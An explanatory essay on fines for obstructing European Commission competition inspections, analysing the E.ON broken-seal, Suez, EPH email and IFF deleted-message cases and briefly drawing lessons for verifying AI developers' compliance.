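# Fines for obstructing European Commission inspections, and whether they are a model for AI verification

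## What must a company do when Commission inspectors arrive, and what can it be fined for?

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), enforces EU competition law. That law bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, such as price-fixing by a cartel, and it bans dominant companies from abusing their position. Cartels operate in secret, and the best evidence is usually in their members' files, mailboxes and phones, so the Commission can visit business premises without warning to look for it. These visits are officially called inspections, but most lawyers call them "dawn raids". A company that hides files, breaks a seal or turns the officials away commits obstruction, and the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its yearly turnover even if it never proves a cartel.

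Anyone checking whether an AI developer keeps to legal limits would face much the same difficulty, because the developer holds most of the records and often the machines too. The Commission's long experience with obstruction is therefore a natural place to look for lessons about AI verification, which means checking compliance with such limits through inspection, testing, records or technical means.

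The current rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), which has applied since 1 May 2004. Article 20 sets out the inspectors' powers, Article 23 covers fines, and Article 24 covers daily payments imposed to make a company comply.

### From the front desk to the sealed room

Inspections depend on surprise. In its *Commission Decision of 14 October 1994 imposing a fine* (1994), a case against the Dutch company Akzo Chemicals, the European Commission reasoned that a company without advance notice has no chance to destroy or remove evidence.

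The inspection of the German energy company E.ON Energie is a fair example of how the first day goes. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), the Commission ordered the inspection on 24 May 2006 because it suspected E.ON companies of anti-competitive agreements. On the afternoon of 29 May, four people from the Commission and six from the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, began the inspection at the company's Munich offices.

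Under the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), inspectors begin by proving their identity, handing over a certified copy of the decision that orders the inspection, and asking someone to sign a minute of delivery, which only confirms receipt. The company may call its lawyers, but the inspectors need not wait for them before entering and taking over offices of their choice. They will accept only a short delay before they start reading documents. E.ON Energie declared that it had no objection to its inspection.

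During the search, inspectors may examine and copy business records in any medium and question staff about facts and documents related to the subject of the inspection. They can search cloud services, servers, laptops and phones, including an employee's private phone if the employee uses it for work and has it on the premises. They use forensic software that makes exact copies of the data and can recover deleted files. Company representatives may watch if they do not interfere. Before the inspectors add anything to the case file, the company can review what they have selected and object that an item is outside the subject of the inspection or that legal professional privilege, which covers certain communications with lawyers, may protect it.

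The inspectors in Munich did not finish on the first day. This is common because, as the Commission explained in a Q&A on the case carried by EUbusiness, inspectors have no power to take away original documents. They must register and copy everything on the spot, and they must keep to office hours unless the company lets them stay longer. For electronic data, inspectors may now take a copy to Brussels in a sealed envelope and invite the company to attend when they open it. At E.ON, the inspectors put the documents they had selected in room G.505. Their leader locked the door and stuck a plastic seal, 90 by 60 millimetres, across the door and the frame. Representatives of the Commission, the Bundeskartellamt and E.ON Energie signed a record of the sealing, and the inspectors left with the key. By the next morning the condition of the seal had changed, and the dispute over it ended in the Commission's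 first fine for a broken seal.

### The duty of active cooperation

Article 20(4) requires a company to "submit" to an inspection that the Commission has ordered by decision. In its *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024), which concern a fragrance manufacturer, the European Commission interprets this as a duty to cooperate actively, under which the company must make available all information relating to the subject of the investigation rather than just keep out of the inspectors' way.

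Much of this cooperation is now work for the IT department. According to the European Commission's explanatory note, inspectors can ask the company to run commands on its systems, temporarily block individual user accounts, disconnect computers from the network, take out drives and put them back, and support them with administrator access. They can also ask for log files that show how staff carried out each request. From the moment it receives the decision, the company must take all appropriate measures to preserve evidence, and this duty continues after the visit. The note is for information only and creates no offences, so a fine has to rest on one of the grounds in the regulation.

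Inspectors need only notify and instruct the people whom the company has authorised to deal with them. The company must then pass the instructions on and make sure that staff follow them. The General Court (2014), which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, held this in a case about the Czech energy group EPH. The inspectors had given their instructions to the head of IT, and a subordinate who had not heard of them undid one. Requiring inspectors to brief every employee would slow down a visit whose length is strictly limited.

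### Inspections by decision and by authorisation

Article 20 provides for two kinds of inspection. Under Article 20(3), the officials carry only a written authorisation that states the subject, the purpose and the possible penalties, and the company may decline the inspection. Under Article 20(4), the Commission first adopts a formal decision, which must also state the starting date and the company's right to go to the Court of Justice. The company must then let the inspectors in, even if it challenges the decision in court.

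If a company refuses to submit to an inspection, the member state must help the inspectors, with the police where appropriate. National law may require a judge's permission for this help. The judge can check that the decision is authentic and that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask the Commission why it suspects the company. The judge cannot question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Commission's file.

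A separate provision, Article 21, covers inspections of private homes. The Commission needs a reasonable suspicion that someone keeps business records there that may help to prove a serious violation, and a national judge must approve the visit beforehand. The Commission can get police help, but it cannot impose a fine for obstruction, because none of the grounds for a fine in Article 23(1) covers an inspection of a home.

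### The grounds for a fine

The first ground for a fine in Article 23(1) that concerns inspections is producing incomplete business records. It applies to both kinds of inspection, so a company that could have refused the officials but chose to admit them must still show them complete records. The European Commission considers that restoring deleted data afterwards does not undo the breach, because the records were incomplete when the company handed them over.

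The Commission can fine a company for refusing to submit to an inspection only if it ordered the inspection by decision. Refusal covers more than keeping inspectors out of the building. In the EPH case, the inspectors had asked for exclusive access to four mailboxes, and the owner of one regained access to it. The General Court held that the loss of exclusive access was itself a refusal to submit, and that the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had altered or deleted an email.

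A third ground for fines covers answers to the inspectors' questions. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer in either kind of inspection. If an employee not authorised to speak for the company gave the answer, the company has a set period to correct it and becomes liable if it does not. The Commission can fine a company for failing or refusing to give a complete answer only in an inspection by decision.

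Breaking a seal is a separate ground for a fine, and it requires the least proof of any ground. The Commission must show that somebody broke a seal its inspectors had fixed, but not that anyone entered the room or took a document.

The remaining grounds for fines concern written requests for information, which may have nothing to do with an inspection. Much as with inspections, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it gives incorrect or misleading information. If the Commission makes the request by decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete or late reply.

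All these grounds require that the company acted "intentionally or negligently". Negligence matters most with seals, which inspectors use when none of them will be present. The Commission argued after the E.ON case, in a text carried by EUbusiness, that it could therefore almost never prove that someone broke a seal on purpose or that papers had gone missing. If it had to prove intent, it would need to post a guard at the door, which would make the seal pointless. Under this rule, a careless company and a dishonest one can face a fine on the same ground and under the same ceiling. The difference between them can affect only the amount, which the Commission sets case by case according to the gravity and length of the breach.

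### What the percentages mean in money

The Commission can fine a company on any ground in Article 23(1) up to 1% of its total turnover in the preceding business year, including sales unrelated to the suspected cartel. The ceiling for the cartel or abuse itself is 10%. If a company refuses an inspection ordered by decision, or withholds information that the Commission has demanded by decision, the Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day until the company complies.

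The Commission fines the "undertaking", the economic unit that competition law holds responsible, which can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. In the EPH case, the Commission fined the parent and its wholly owned subsidiary jointly, so that it could collect the whole sum from either.

Suppose inspectors visit a subsidiary with sales of €200 million, and the group it belongs to forms one undertaking with total sales of €2 billion. The fine for obstruction can then reach 1% of the group's sales, or €20 million, rather than the €2 million it would be if based on the subsidiary's sales alone. The ceiling for the main infringement is €200 million. The group's average daily turnover is about €5.5 million, so periodic penalty payments could reach about €274,000 a day. Article 24 sets no limit on their total, and after 73 days at the full rate they would exceed the ceiling for the obstruction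 fine. The Commission may set a lower final sum once the company has complied.

Fines under Article 23 are not criminal penalties. They fall on undertakings, so an employee who deletes a file or peels off a seal is not fined personally. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### From 5,000 units of account to 1% of turnover

For four decades, the fines for obstruction were very small. The Council of the European Economic Community's *Regulation No 17* (1962) allowed fines of up to 10% of turnover for the main infringement, but it set the amounts for obstruction in units of account, the Community's budget currency. One unit later became one ecu and, from 1999, one euro.

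| | Regulation No 17 (1962) | Regulation 1/2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for obstruction | 100 to 5,000 units of account | up to 1% of turnover |
| Fine for the main infringement | 1,000 to 1,000,000 units, or more, up to 10% of turnover | up to 10% of turnover |
| Periodic penalty payment, per day | 50 to 1,000 units | up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Power to seal rooms and records | none | yes |

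For the €2 billion group in the example, the maximum fine for obstruction went from €5,000 to €20 million.

The Akzo case shows how the old amounts worked. On 6 October 1993 inspectors investigating the salt market followed an organisation chart to the Akzo group's offices in Arnhem. A company lawyer told them that Akzo Chemicals had no offices there. One of the men present was a director of Akzo Chemicals with an office in the building, but he did not contradict the lawyer. The next day the company declined to arrange access to that office. On 15 October the Commission imposed a periodic penalty payment. The company received the decision on 19 October and let the inspectors in under protest that day, thirteen days after they first arrived. A year later the Commission fined Akzo Chemicals 5,000 ecu, the maximum allowed.

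Akzo had argued that the office belonged to the parent company. The European Commission replied that an office counts as a company's premises if the company does business there, because otherwise a firm could keep inspectors away from its managers by putting them in a building owned by a sister company. A second formal decision, with officials waiting at the door, seems more likely to have changed Akzo's mind than a charge of at most 1,000 ecu a day, although the published decision doesn't establish the company's motives.

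The 2003 percentages may change, because the Commission is revising the regulation. As of December 2025, the timetable was a proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and agreement among the member states from 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

### Why a separate decision matters

Because a separate fine for obstruction could not exceed 5,000 units, the Commission had an obvious reason to add to the fine in the case that the inspection served instead. It treated the obstruction as an aggravating circumstance of the cartel, which by its own account had raised fines by several million euros. It names *Industrial Bags*, *Bitumen* and *Professional Videotapes* as examples. The Commission had already fined obstruction by separate decision in the Akzo case in 1994, although it described its €38 million fine on E.ON Energie in January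 2008 as the first of that kind. The 2008 fine was the first separate fine large enough for a big company to notice.

Increasing the main fine to punish obstruction works only if there is a main fine. Sometimes the Commission cannot prove the infringement, which is rather likely when the company has destroyed the evidence, so more effective obstruction is less likely to be punished. The main case may also end in commitments under Article 9. The Commission then makes the company's promise to change its conduct binding and concludes that there are "no longer grounds for action", without finding an infringement that could carry a fine. And if the main fine is already at the ceiling of 10% of turnover, the Commission cannot increase it for obstruction.

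When the Commission fines a company for obstruction in a separate decision, it has to prove only the obstruction. It fined E.ON Energie while it was still investigating the German electricity market, and the fine did not depend on the outcome of that investigation.

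## How was it shown that the seals at E.ON and Suez had been broken?

When the inspectors returned to E.ON Energie's Munich offices at about 08:45 on 30 May 2006, the seal was still on the door of room G.505, in one piece. But the word "VOID" had appeared all over it, and glue was visible along its lower and right-hand edges, as if someone had peeled it off and put it back about 2 millimetres out of place. The inspectors had not yet listed or copied all the documents in the room, so they could not tell whether any were missing.

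The Commission fined E.ON Energie €38 million over the broken seal, and two courts upheld the decision, although nobody has established who touched the seal or whether anyone entered the room that night. Almost all the evidence concerned the condition of one plastic label, so the case is a good test of how much such a label can prove. Four years later, Suez Environnement admitted that an employee had broken a seal.

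### How the seal works

The seal was a blue adhesive label with the yellow stars of the European flag and a printed warning about fines. 3M made it in December 2002. About two thirds of it was stuck to the painted door and the rest to the aluminium frame, so nobody could open the door without pulling part of it loose.

The plastic film is too strong to tear easily. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, when somebody peels the film away, some of the white adhesive stays on the door, repeating the word "VOID" in letters about 5 millimetres high. The film turns transparent in the same places, so the word also shows on the label. Pressing the label back down does not make the letters disappear.

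The Commission's Q&A on the case, carried by EUbusiness, described two further signs that a label had been removed and put back. It is very hard to replace a label in exactly the same spot, so traces of glue are left beside it. Small bits of adhesive also end up on parts of the film's back that had none before. The inspectors recorded both signs at room G.505, along with the lettering.

Labels like this can fail in two ways. A label that sticks badly, perhaps because the door is greasy, may come off without leaving letters, so the inspectors miss a real opening. Letters might also appear when nobody has lifted the label, giving a false alarm. Only a false alarm could have cleared E.ON, but several of its complaints about the seal, even if true, would have made a missed opening more likely.

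### What the Commission had to go on

At about 09:15 the team leader opened the door. The part of the seal on the door came away, while the part on the frame stayed in place. Representatives of the Commission and the Bundeskartellamt signed a report on the broken seal, but E.ON refused to sign it. Someone took the photographs with a mobile phone that afternoon, so no picture shows the seal before the door was opened, even though the case depended on what it had looked like.

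The Commission used witness evidence in place of the missing pictures. All ten members of the inspection team filled in questionnaires. Six had watched the sealing and confirmed that the label had been put on properly, and the eight who were present the next morning confirmed that it had changed. All ten worked for the two authorities running the inspection, so their evidence should be treated with some caution. However, E.ON's own representative had signed the record of the sealing without objecting.

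Over the following months the Commission questioned E.ON, its security service, the cleaning company and 3M. It also hired an adhesives expert, who tested the seals and wrote two reports. E.ON submitted three opinions from a scientific institute. The Commission adopted its decision on 30 January 2008, twenty months after the inspection.

E.ON damaged its credibility over the keys. It first argued that the Commission had taken the only key to the room, according to the Commission's press release, reproduced in the Portuguese blog post *Comissão impõe multa à E.ON por esta ter quebrado um selo* (2008). It later emerged that 20 other master keys were in circulation. Two weeks before the decision, the Commission received sworn statements from 20 keyholders that they had either not been in that part of the building or not opened the door between 19:00 and 09:30. These statements did little to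 help E.ON, because they concerned the door and not the seal.

### E.ON's other explanations

The General Court examined E.ON's explanations in its 2010 judgment. On appeal in 2012, the Court of Justice could review only points of law, so it could not revisit the findings about glue, doors and detergent unless the General Court had distorted the evidence.

E.ON first suggested that a cleaner had moved the seal while wiping the door. It later argued that the cleaning product, Synto, could have made the letters appear on a seal that nobody had moved. The Commission obtained the exact detergent used that night from the cleaning company and had it tested. The General Court held that E.ON had not proved that Synto created a risk of a false alarm. It added that E.ON should in any case have told the cleaning company what the seal meant and made sure that the cleaner did not break it. E.ON's first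 explanation would therefore hardly have helped it even if true, because the cleaner would have broken the seal through E.ON's carelessness.

Another possible explanation was vibration from conference preparations in the room next door. In the text carried by EUbusiness, the Commission accepted that vibration might loosen a strip of 1 to 2 millimetres along the gap between door and frame, but said it would not make letters appear across the whole surface and could not explain the glue at the edges and on the back. The General Court found no proof that vibration or the humidity in Munich that night, alone or together, had changed the seal.

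The seal's age was a more awkward point for the Commission, because the label was almost three and a half years old and had passed its maximum shelf life. The Commission maintained that its seals have no expiry date, that only the product guarantee might have run out, and that neither the manufacturer's experience nor its own tests showed that age affected how the seals worked. The General Court noted that other seals from the same batch that the inspectors had used in the same building had shown no false alarm. E.ON replied that mass production can yield a single faulty item, and that the other seals had been on three filing cabinets rather than on a soundproof door with an aluminium frame. The Court of Justice dismissed the point about surfaces because E.ON had not challenged the finding that this type of seal suits practically any surface.

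E.ON also argued that nobody had cleaned the door properly before sealing it, and that 3M's technical leaflet did not mention anodised aluminium, the frame's material. According to the leaflet, however, dirt weakens the adhesive, so the letters may fail to appear when someone removes the seal. The General Court reasoned that an unsuitable surface could have the same effect. E.ON also pointed out that 3M recommends extra security measures where tampering could cause heavy financial loss. The court answered that 3M was warning its customers about openings the label might miss.

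The institute's three opinions covered pulling, pressing and peeling, and then the effects of the cleaning agent Synto, ageing and humidity. The General Court criticised the small samples and the quantity of Synto used. E.ON had also refused to use original seals and to let a Commission official attend the tests. The refusal to use original seals seems more important than the sample sizes, because tests on a different label could not show much about the seal on the door.

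One of E.ON's arguments is harder to dismiss. The day after the discovery, the company put on record that the lettering on the door frame was intact when the remaining part of the seal came off. E.ON argued that, on the Commission's own account of how the seal works, sticking it back down should have damaged the letters. It concluded that nobody could have lifted and replaced the part on the frame, so the letters there must have appeared by themselves, and the same could have happened on the door. The General Court considered the state of the letters on the frame irrelevant, because the other evidence showed that someone had removed the seal from the door during the night. The Court of Justice treated the argument as an attempt to reopen the facts and did not examine the physics.

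### Who had to prove what

The Commission must prove an infringement of competition law, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt the judges still have, because the EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to competition fines. E.ON complained that the General Court had stated this rule and then reversed it by requiring the company to prove that the seal was unreliable.

What an accused company must do to defend itself depends on the evidence against it. Sometimes the Commission infers a cartel only because it sees no other explanation for companies' behaviour, such as raising prices in parallel. The company can then have the decision annulled by offering another plausible explanation. It has a harder task if the Commission has shown that it attended meetings whose purpose was plainly anti-competitive. In *Montecatini* (1999), the Court of Justice accepted that such a company must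 supply another explanation of what happened at the meetings.

The General Court applied the same rule of proof to the broken seal as to the meetings. Once the Commission has evidence that is in principle sufficient, the company must prove that the circumstance it relies on existed and that this circumstance casts doubt on the Commission's evidence. For example, E.ON could show that the seal was past its shelf life, but not that old seals display "VOID" without anyone lifting them.

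E.ON objected that a broken seal is ambiguous, unlike the record of a meeting. The objection has some force, because the letters prove that someone lifted the label only if nothing else can produce them, and the Commission itself relied on its expert and the manufacturer to rule out every other cause. That seems similar to the reasoning in the parallel-pricing cases, where a plausible alternative explanation is enough to rebut the Commission's case. The choice of rule may not have changed the result for E.ON, because the Commission had tested the alternatives and they did not look plausible. It would matter more to a company against which the Commission had less evidence.

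The Court of Justice's advocate general, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, also noticed that the rule was partly new, because it went further than the principles in the earlier judgments the General Court had cited (Bot, 2012, *Opinion of Advocate General Bot delivered on 21 June 2012*). He nevertheless found no error. He considered it obvious that a company relying on the age of a seal must show a causal link between the age and the letters.

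The Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had respected the presumption of innocence. The Commission had first established the breach with a body of evidence, including the inspectors' report, and E.ON had to answer it only after that. This reasonably explains why the burden did not start with the company. The next step is less reassuring, because E.ON had to prove its explanation to the required legal standard and could not simply raise a doubt.

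The rule has an exception when the Commission's own conduct has made it impossible for the company to produce the proof. E.ON invoked it because the Commission had used an out-of-date seal and opened the door without first securing the evidence. The General Court found that the Commission had not caused any relevant uncertainty, and the Court of Justice could not revisit that finding. The finding seems generous to the Commission, because its inspectors could have photographed the seal before they touched the door, and E.ON could not reconstruct the seal's earlier condition afterwards.

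### Could a faulty seal convict an innocent company?

Suppose one label in a large batch is defective and the letters appear overnight by themselves. The company has done nothing wrong, but it has to prove a defect in a label it did not make, buy or choose. Good results from other labels will count against the company, although they may have no bearing on the faulty one.

The Court of Justice replied that the Commission could not use seals at all if a company could discredit one merely by suggesting that it might be defective. A company therefore needs evidence of a defect in the particular seal. The Court's argument rests on what inspections need in order to work, which is a good reason to reject a bare suggestion, but it is not evidence of how often seals give false alarms. The Commission had to rely on testing to establish that.

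The test results are favourable but less conclusive than they sound. Even if one seal in a hundred gave a false alarm, the three on the filing cabinets would all behave properly 97% of the time, so the fact that they did is weak evidence. The Commission reported that it had since tested many seals from the batch and that all had worked, but it didn't say how many. It would take about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below one in a hundred. 3M, which sells the seals, told the Commission that similar ones had been in use for decades with no known malfunction.

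The Commission's expert was not entirely independent of the Commission either. In October 2007 the Commission asked him to "confirm" that E.ON's combination of factors "cannot have led" to a false alarm, and to explain why the institute's opinions did not undermine his own. The General Court accepted this, partly because he had reworded the questions as open ones before answering them.

The position of the seal is the better evidence against a false alarm. Ageing adhesive might release some letters, but it seems unlikely to move a label 2 millimetres upwards and sideways and leave glue on new parts of its back. On the whole, the finding that somebody broke the seal looks sound, although the question about the letters on the frame remains unresolved.

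The Commission could have avoided most of the doubt in the case by using labels within their shelf life and photographing them both when it sealed the room and when it returned. If inspectors ever seal server rooms or equipment at an AI developer, they will face the same dispute over false alarms, and these precautions would be easy to take.

### Why carelessness was enough

The Commission relied on E.ON's control of the building and never identified who broke the seal. E.ON did not dispute that only people it had authorised were inside that night. The General Court rejected E.ON's attempt to limit its responsibility to the 20 keyholders, because the others in the building were also there with its permission.

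E.ON was found to have broken the seal "at least negligently". The General Court of the European Union explained in its press release on the judgment, *Le Tribunal confirme l'amende de 38 millions d'euros infligée à E.ON Energie* (2010), that E.ON had to take every measure necessary to prevent anyone from tampering with the seal. E.ON had been clearly informed what the seal meant and what would follow if someone broke it. The Commission pointed out that E.ON had a security service but had not told everyone in the building to leave the seal alone.

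This comes close to making a company answer for any seal broken on its premises. According to the law firm Fieldfisher's *Breaching the seal*, the Commission allows an exception for a force of nature, which the firm presumes means something like an earthquake. A break-in by an outsider might also be a defence, because the courts relied on the fact that only authorised people were present. An employee acting alone is a harder case. Fieldfisher imagines staff who have taken part in a cartel trying to protect themselves, and their interests may differ sharply from the company's. Still, the employer can warn its staff or post a guard, whereas the inspectors leave for the night.

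E.ON argued that the Commission should at least have had to show that someone opened the door or took documents, since the seal was there to prevent this. According to the Court of Justice, the harm the rules guard against is done as soon as the seal is broken, because nobody can then be sure that the evidence in the room is intact. The inspectors at E.ON had no list of the documents in the room, so they could not check whether anything was missing. The court therefore saw no need for the keyholders to testify in person, especially as they had already given sworn statements.

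### Suez Environnement and an admitted breach

The second seal case did not require this forensic work. From 13 to 16 April 2010 the Commission inspected several French water companies that it suspected of anti-competitive behaviour, including Lyonnaise des Eaux, a subsidiary of Suez Environnement. On the second morning, according to Agence Europe's *Suez Environment and LDE are fined for breach of a seal* (2011), the officials found a broken seal at the subsidiary's headquarters and immediately began to investigate.

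The Commission opened formal proceedings on 4 June 2010 (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2010). Lyonnaise des Eaux and its parent admitted that one of the subsidiary's employees had broken the seal, but said it was unintentional. *EU fines Suez Environnement over antitrust probe* (EUbusiness, 2011) quotes the company's word, "inadvertent". The Commission fined the two companies €8 million on 24 May 2011. The inspection was part of a wider case about water services, which the Commission later said it intended to close, according to Veolia, another French water company.

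Because Suez admitted that an employee had broken the seal, it did not argue about shelf life or adhesives, and the Commission did not have to prove that the label worked. In E.ON's case, the company, the Commission and two courts spent more than six years on whether the seal had been broken. Suez said that its employee had acted by accident, but this could not defeat the charge, because negligence is enough. The public accounts of the case do not independently confirm that it was an accident.

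Suez and its subsidiary also cooperated immediately and supplied more information than they had to, which the Commission took into account when it set the fine. The case took a little over thirteen months from the discovery to the decision, compared with twenty months in the E.ON case, probably largely because the Commission had to spend time checking E.ON's successive expert opinions.

The two decisions also differ in whom the Commission held liable. E.ON AG wholly owned E.ON Energie, but the Commission fined only the subsidiary. In the French case, it fined both Lyonnaise des Eaux and its parent, Suez Environnement, although the employee worked for Lyonnaise des Eaux and the seal was at that company's headquarters. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2011) notes that Suez Environnement owned all of Lyonnaise des Eaux. Since the two formed one undertaking, the Commission could hold the parent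 liable without showing that anyone there had ordered the breach or known about it.

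## When does handling email or phone messages become obstruction?

Sealing a room overnight does not stop people from opening their email at home. Soon after they arrive, inspectors therefore ask the company to block the email accounts of a few key people, usually by changing each password to one that only the inspectors know. According to the European Commission's *EC welcomes General Court judgment confirming its inspection powers* (2014), the block helps to prevent people from destroying messages, and inspectors also need to read the emails that staff exchange during the visit. People who have just learned that they are under suspicion may discuss it in those emails.

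The Commission first fined a company for obstructing an electronic search in 2012, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Crackdown on IT Obstruction of Dawn Raids*. The company, EPH, had let the inspectors in, and nobody showed that it had deleted any emails.

### Three days in Prague

According to the General Court, seven people from the Commission and four from the Czech competition authority began inspecting the Prague offices of EPH and its subsidiary EP Investment Advisors at 09:30 on 24 November 2009. They gave the inspection decision and the explanatory note to a man who was both executive director of the subsidiary and a board member of the parent. The companies said they had no objection.

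The two companies had been sold the month before and did not yet have their own IT department. The IT department of a bank in their former parent's group still ran their email on that group's server. Its eight employees worked in one room on the third floor. At about 11:30 an inspector asked the head of the department to block four email accounts, including the director's, until the inspectors said otherwise. An IT employee changed the passwords at around 12:30, with the inspector and the head of IT present.

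The block on one account lasted about an hour and a half. At around 14:00 its owner, a public relations expert who acted as the companies' spokesman, called the IT department from home because he could not get into his email, and the employee who answered reset his password. A log file later showed continuous access to the account from 14:50 until 13:05 the next day. The inspectors found out only on the second day, when one of them tried to open the account and the password no longer worked.

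At about noon on that second day, the director asked the head of IT to stop new emails from reaching the four blocked accounts. The IT staff did this only for the director's account, and his new messages stayed on the server. The inspectors found out at noon on the third day, when they noticed that his inbox contained no new mail and the head of IT explained why.

He also signed minutes describing both incidents. The minutes and the log file gave the Commission much firmer evidence than it had at E.ON, and the companies did not dispute either in court. In March 2012 the Commission fined the two companies €2.5 million for refusing to submit to the inspection, and the General Court dismissed their challenge in November 2014.

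### One careless act and one deliberate act

The Commission treated the reopening of the account as negligent and the diversion of email as intentional. It attributed the negligence to the head of IT, who had not passed the instruction on to the people who answered the phone, even though an inspector had briefed him separately and in detail. The companies maintained that the spokesman had been unaware of the inspection, although the day before it began he had commented in the Czech press on the threat of an investigation and emailed the article to the director. The Commission did not hold this against the companies. Because it relied on the head of IT's omission, it did not have to prove what the spokesman knew or intended when he rang.

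The inspectors had instructed the director and the head of IT directly, and both knew that only the inspectors were to have access to the four accounts. The Commission therefore concluded that they must have known that diverting the mail was a breach. This is a fairly undemanding test of intent, because the Commission had to show only that the two knowingly did something the instructions ruled out. It did not have to show that the director was trying to hide a particular message.

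In their defence, the companies said that the director had told the inspectors he planned to stop the mail, but they had no evidence of this. They also said he had understood that he was not to tell anyone about the inspection. That might help explain why colleagues did not know about the block, but it is hard to see why it would lead him to divert his own email. The General Court noted that the companies had offered no plausible alternative to the Commission's account.

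### Does the Commission have to show that data are missing?

The companies' main defence was that nothing had been lost. They argued that the emails were still on the server, where the inspectors could have looked at any time, and that the Commission should have checked the latest backup before accusing anyone of obstruction. They added that the Commission had recovered deleted files in an earlier case.

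The General Court replied that inspectors are entitled to find evidence where it is normally kept, which for emails means the account itself. They do not have to search the rest of the company's systems for another copy, and the Commission did not have to try again just because it had once recovered files elsewhere. The defence was also weak on the facts, because the inspectors had tried to restore some files, but the result was "strange" and many documents were still missing.

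The courts had reasoned in the same way about E.ON's seal, although in that case nobody had a list of the papers in the sealed room, whereas someone could in principle compare a mailbox with a backup. But EPH's backup was on a server that the inspectors did not control, and the department that ran it was the one that had reopened one account and diverted the mail from another. If the existence of a copy were a complete defence, inspectors would have to show that every other copy was missing or unreliable before they could object to losing the one they had asked for.

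The companies also argued that the diversion had been short and had affected only a few unimportant emails, in an inspection that went back to 2006. The General Court held that diverting emails covered by the inspection decision was a breach, regardless of their number or importance. It also made no difference that the Commission had brought no competition case against the companies, because inspections take place at the start of an inquiry, when nobody can yet say whether there was an infringement.

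The companies also argued that the inspectors had not properly explained the rules and the penalties. The court answered that the inspection decision set out both, and that the duty to cooperate begins when the company receives the decision, not when a particular employee hears about it. The companies pointed out that the head of IT worked for someone else, but this made no difference because he was doing their work under their direction and the director had named him as the person responsible. Under this ruling, a business that pays an outside firm to run its email can be fined for that firm's mistakes during an inspection.

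The companies' best argument was that a blocked account, unlike a seal on a door, is not visible, so the Commission should have to explain more. The court rejected this because the instructions had been clear. Still, the companies fairly described what went wrong with the first account. From home, the spokesman would have seen only that he could not log in, and he did what most people would do.

The Commission apparently saw some need for clearer written guidance. It reissued its explanatory note in March 2013, a year after the fine, and according to the National Law Review this was the first version to say explicitly that a company must make IT staff available to help block email accounts. A clearer note might have prevented the first incident if someone had shown it to the IT staff, but probably not the second, because the two men responsible had already heard the instruction in person.

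### The deleted messages at IFF

In March 2023 the Commission inspected several fragrance companies, including the French subsidiary of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American manufacturer. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024), the inspection took place from 7 to 10 March, and a senior employee of both the subsidiary and its parent deleted WhatsApp messages on his work phone after he learned that he was a target. He had exchanged the messages with a competitor.

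The inspectors asked to see several employees' phones, and IFF handed over one of them without mentioning that messages had been deleted from it. The European Commission says its forensic specialists examined the phone during the visit and found evidence that someone had deleted data after the company received the inspection decision. When confronted, IFF immediately admitted the deletion and helped restore the messages the same day.

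The inspectors recovered "most or possibly all" of the deleted data that mattered to the investigation. In its questions and answers on the case, the Commission states simply that the team could recover the data, but the cautious wording is probably more accurate. Forensic software can recover messages that left a trace on the phone, but it cannot show that there were no others. This is a practical reason for the Commission's rule that restoring data does not undo the breach.

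The Commission charged IFF with producing incomplete records rather than with refusing to submit to the inspection, the ground it had used against EPH. It did not need to show that anyone had given an instruction about that particular phone, because the general duty to preserve evidence covered it.

The published accounts do not suggest that IFF's managers ordered the deletion or knew about it, but the company was still liable. The General Court had explained in the EPH case that the Commission need only show that someone generally authorised to act for the company acted unlawfully. This rule makes practical sense because the employees with most to hide are often the ones whose messages the inspectors most want, and if a company could disown their actions, it would face no fine when they destroyed evidence.

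The rule is still hard on an employer that has done what it can. A company can order staff not to delete anything and collect their phones quickly, but it may not be able to stop a frightened employee from deleting messages before he hands his phone over. IFF did not test whether a prompt warning and quick collection could be a defence, because it accepted liability. The Commission fined it €15.9 million after a reduction for cooperation. The investigation into the fragrance industry was still open then, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages* (2024).

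National authorities had already imposed fines for similar conduct. Steptoe's *High Cost of Obstruction and Benefits of Cooperation* describes a Dutch fine in 2019. In September 2023 the Polish authority fined two companies over WhatsApp messages deleted during an inspection into coffee machine prices.

### How a mailbox differs from a sealed room

Electronic systems can record interference far better than a plastic seal can. At E.ON, nobody established who had lifted the seal or when. At EPH, the log showed access times to the minute, and the IT staff could identify the colleague who had reset the password.

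But logs expose obstruction only if somebody checks them. When the inspectors returned to the door at E.ON, they could see "VOID" printed across the seal. At EPH, by contrast, an account stayed open for most of a day before an inspector happened to try it, and the only sign of the diversion was that no new email had arrived. Inspectors might not have suspected anything if the director normally received little email. The company's own systems also produce the logs, so inspectors have to trust that nobody has altered them or find a way to check.

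The bigger difference is that inspectors have physical control of paper files once they have seized them. The General Court observed that electronic files can be concealed quickly even while the inspectors are in the room, so the inspectors do not know whether what they have is complete. A block on an email account is a setting that anyone with the right administrator access can reverse. When the companies argued that deleted emails are often recoverable, the court answered that some shredded paper is too, and that electronic files are still easy to manipulate. Inspectors at an AI developer would depend on its administrators in much the same way, because the developer or its cloud provider runs the systems that hold the records.

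The EPH case shows how quickly a company has to pass inspectors' instructions on to its staff. The inspectors arrived at 09:30 and the passwords changed at around 12:30, so for three hours all four people could still use their accounts. The companies then had about 90 minutes to tell the rest of the IT department before the spokesman rang. They claimed that the head of IT had not had time to tell his staff. That is hard to believe of eight people sharing a room, and the court noted that the companies had not mentioned it in a letter of explanation sent four days after the inspection.

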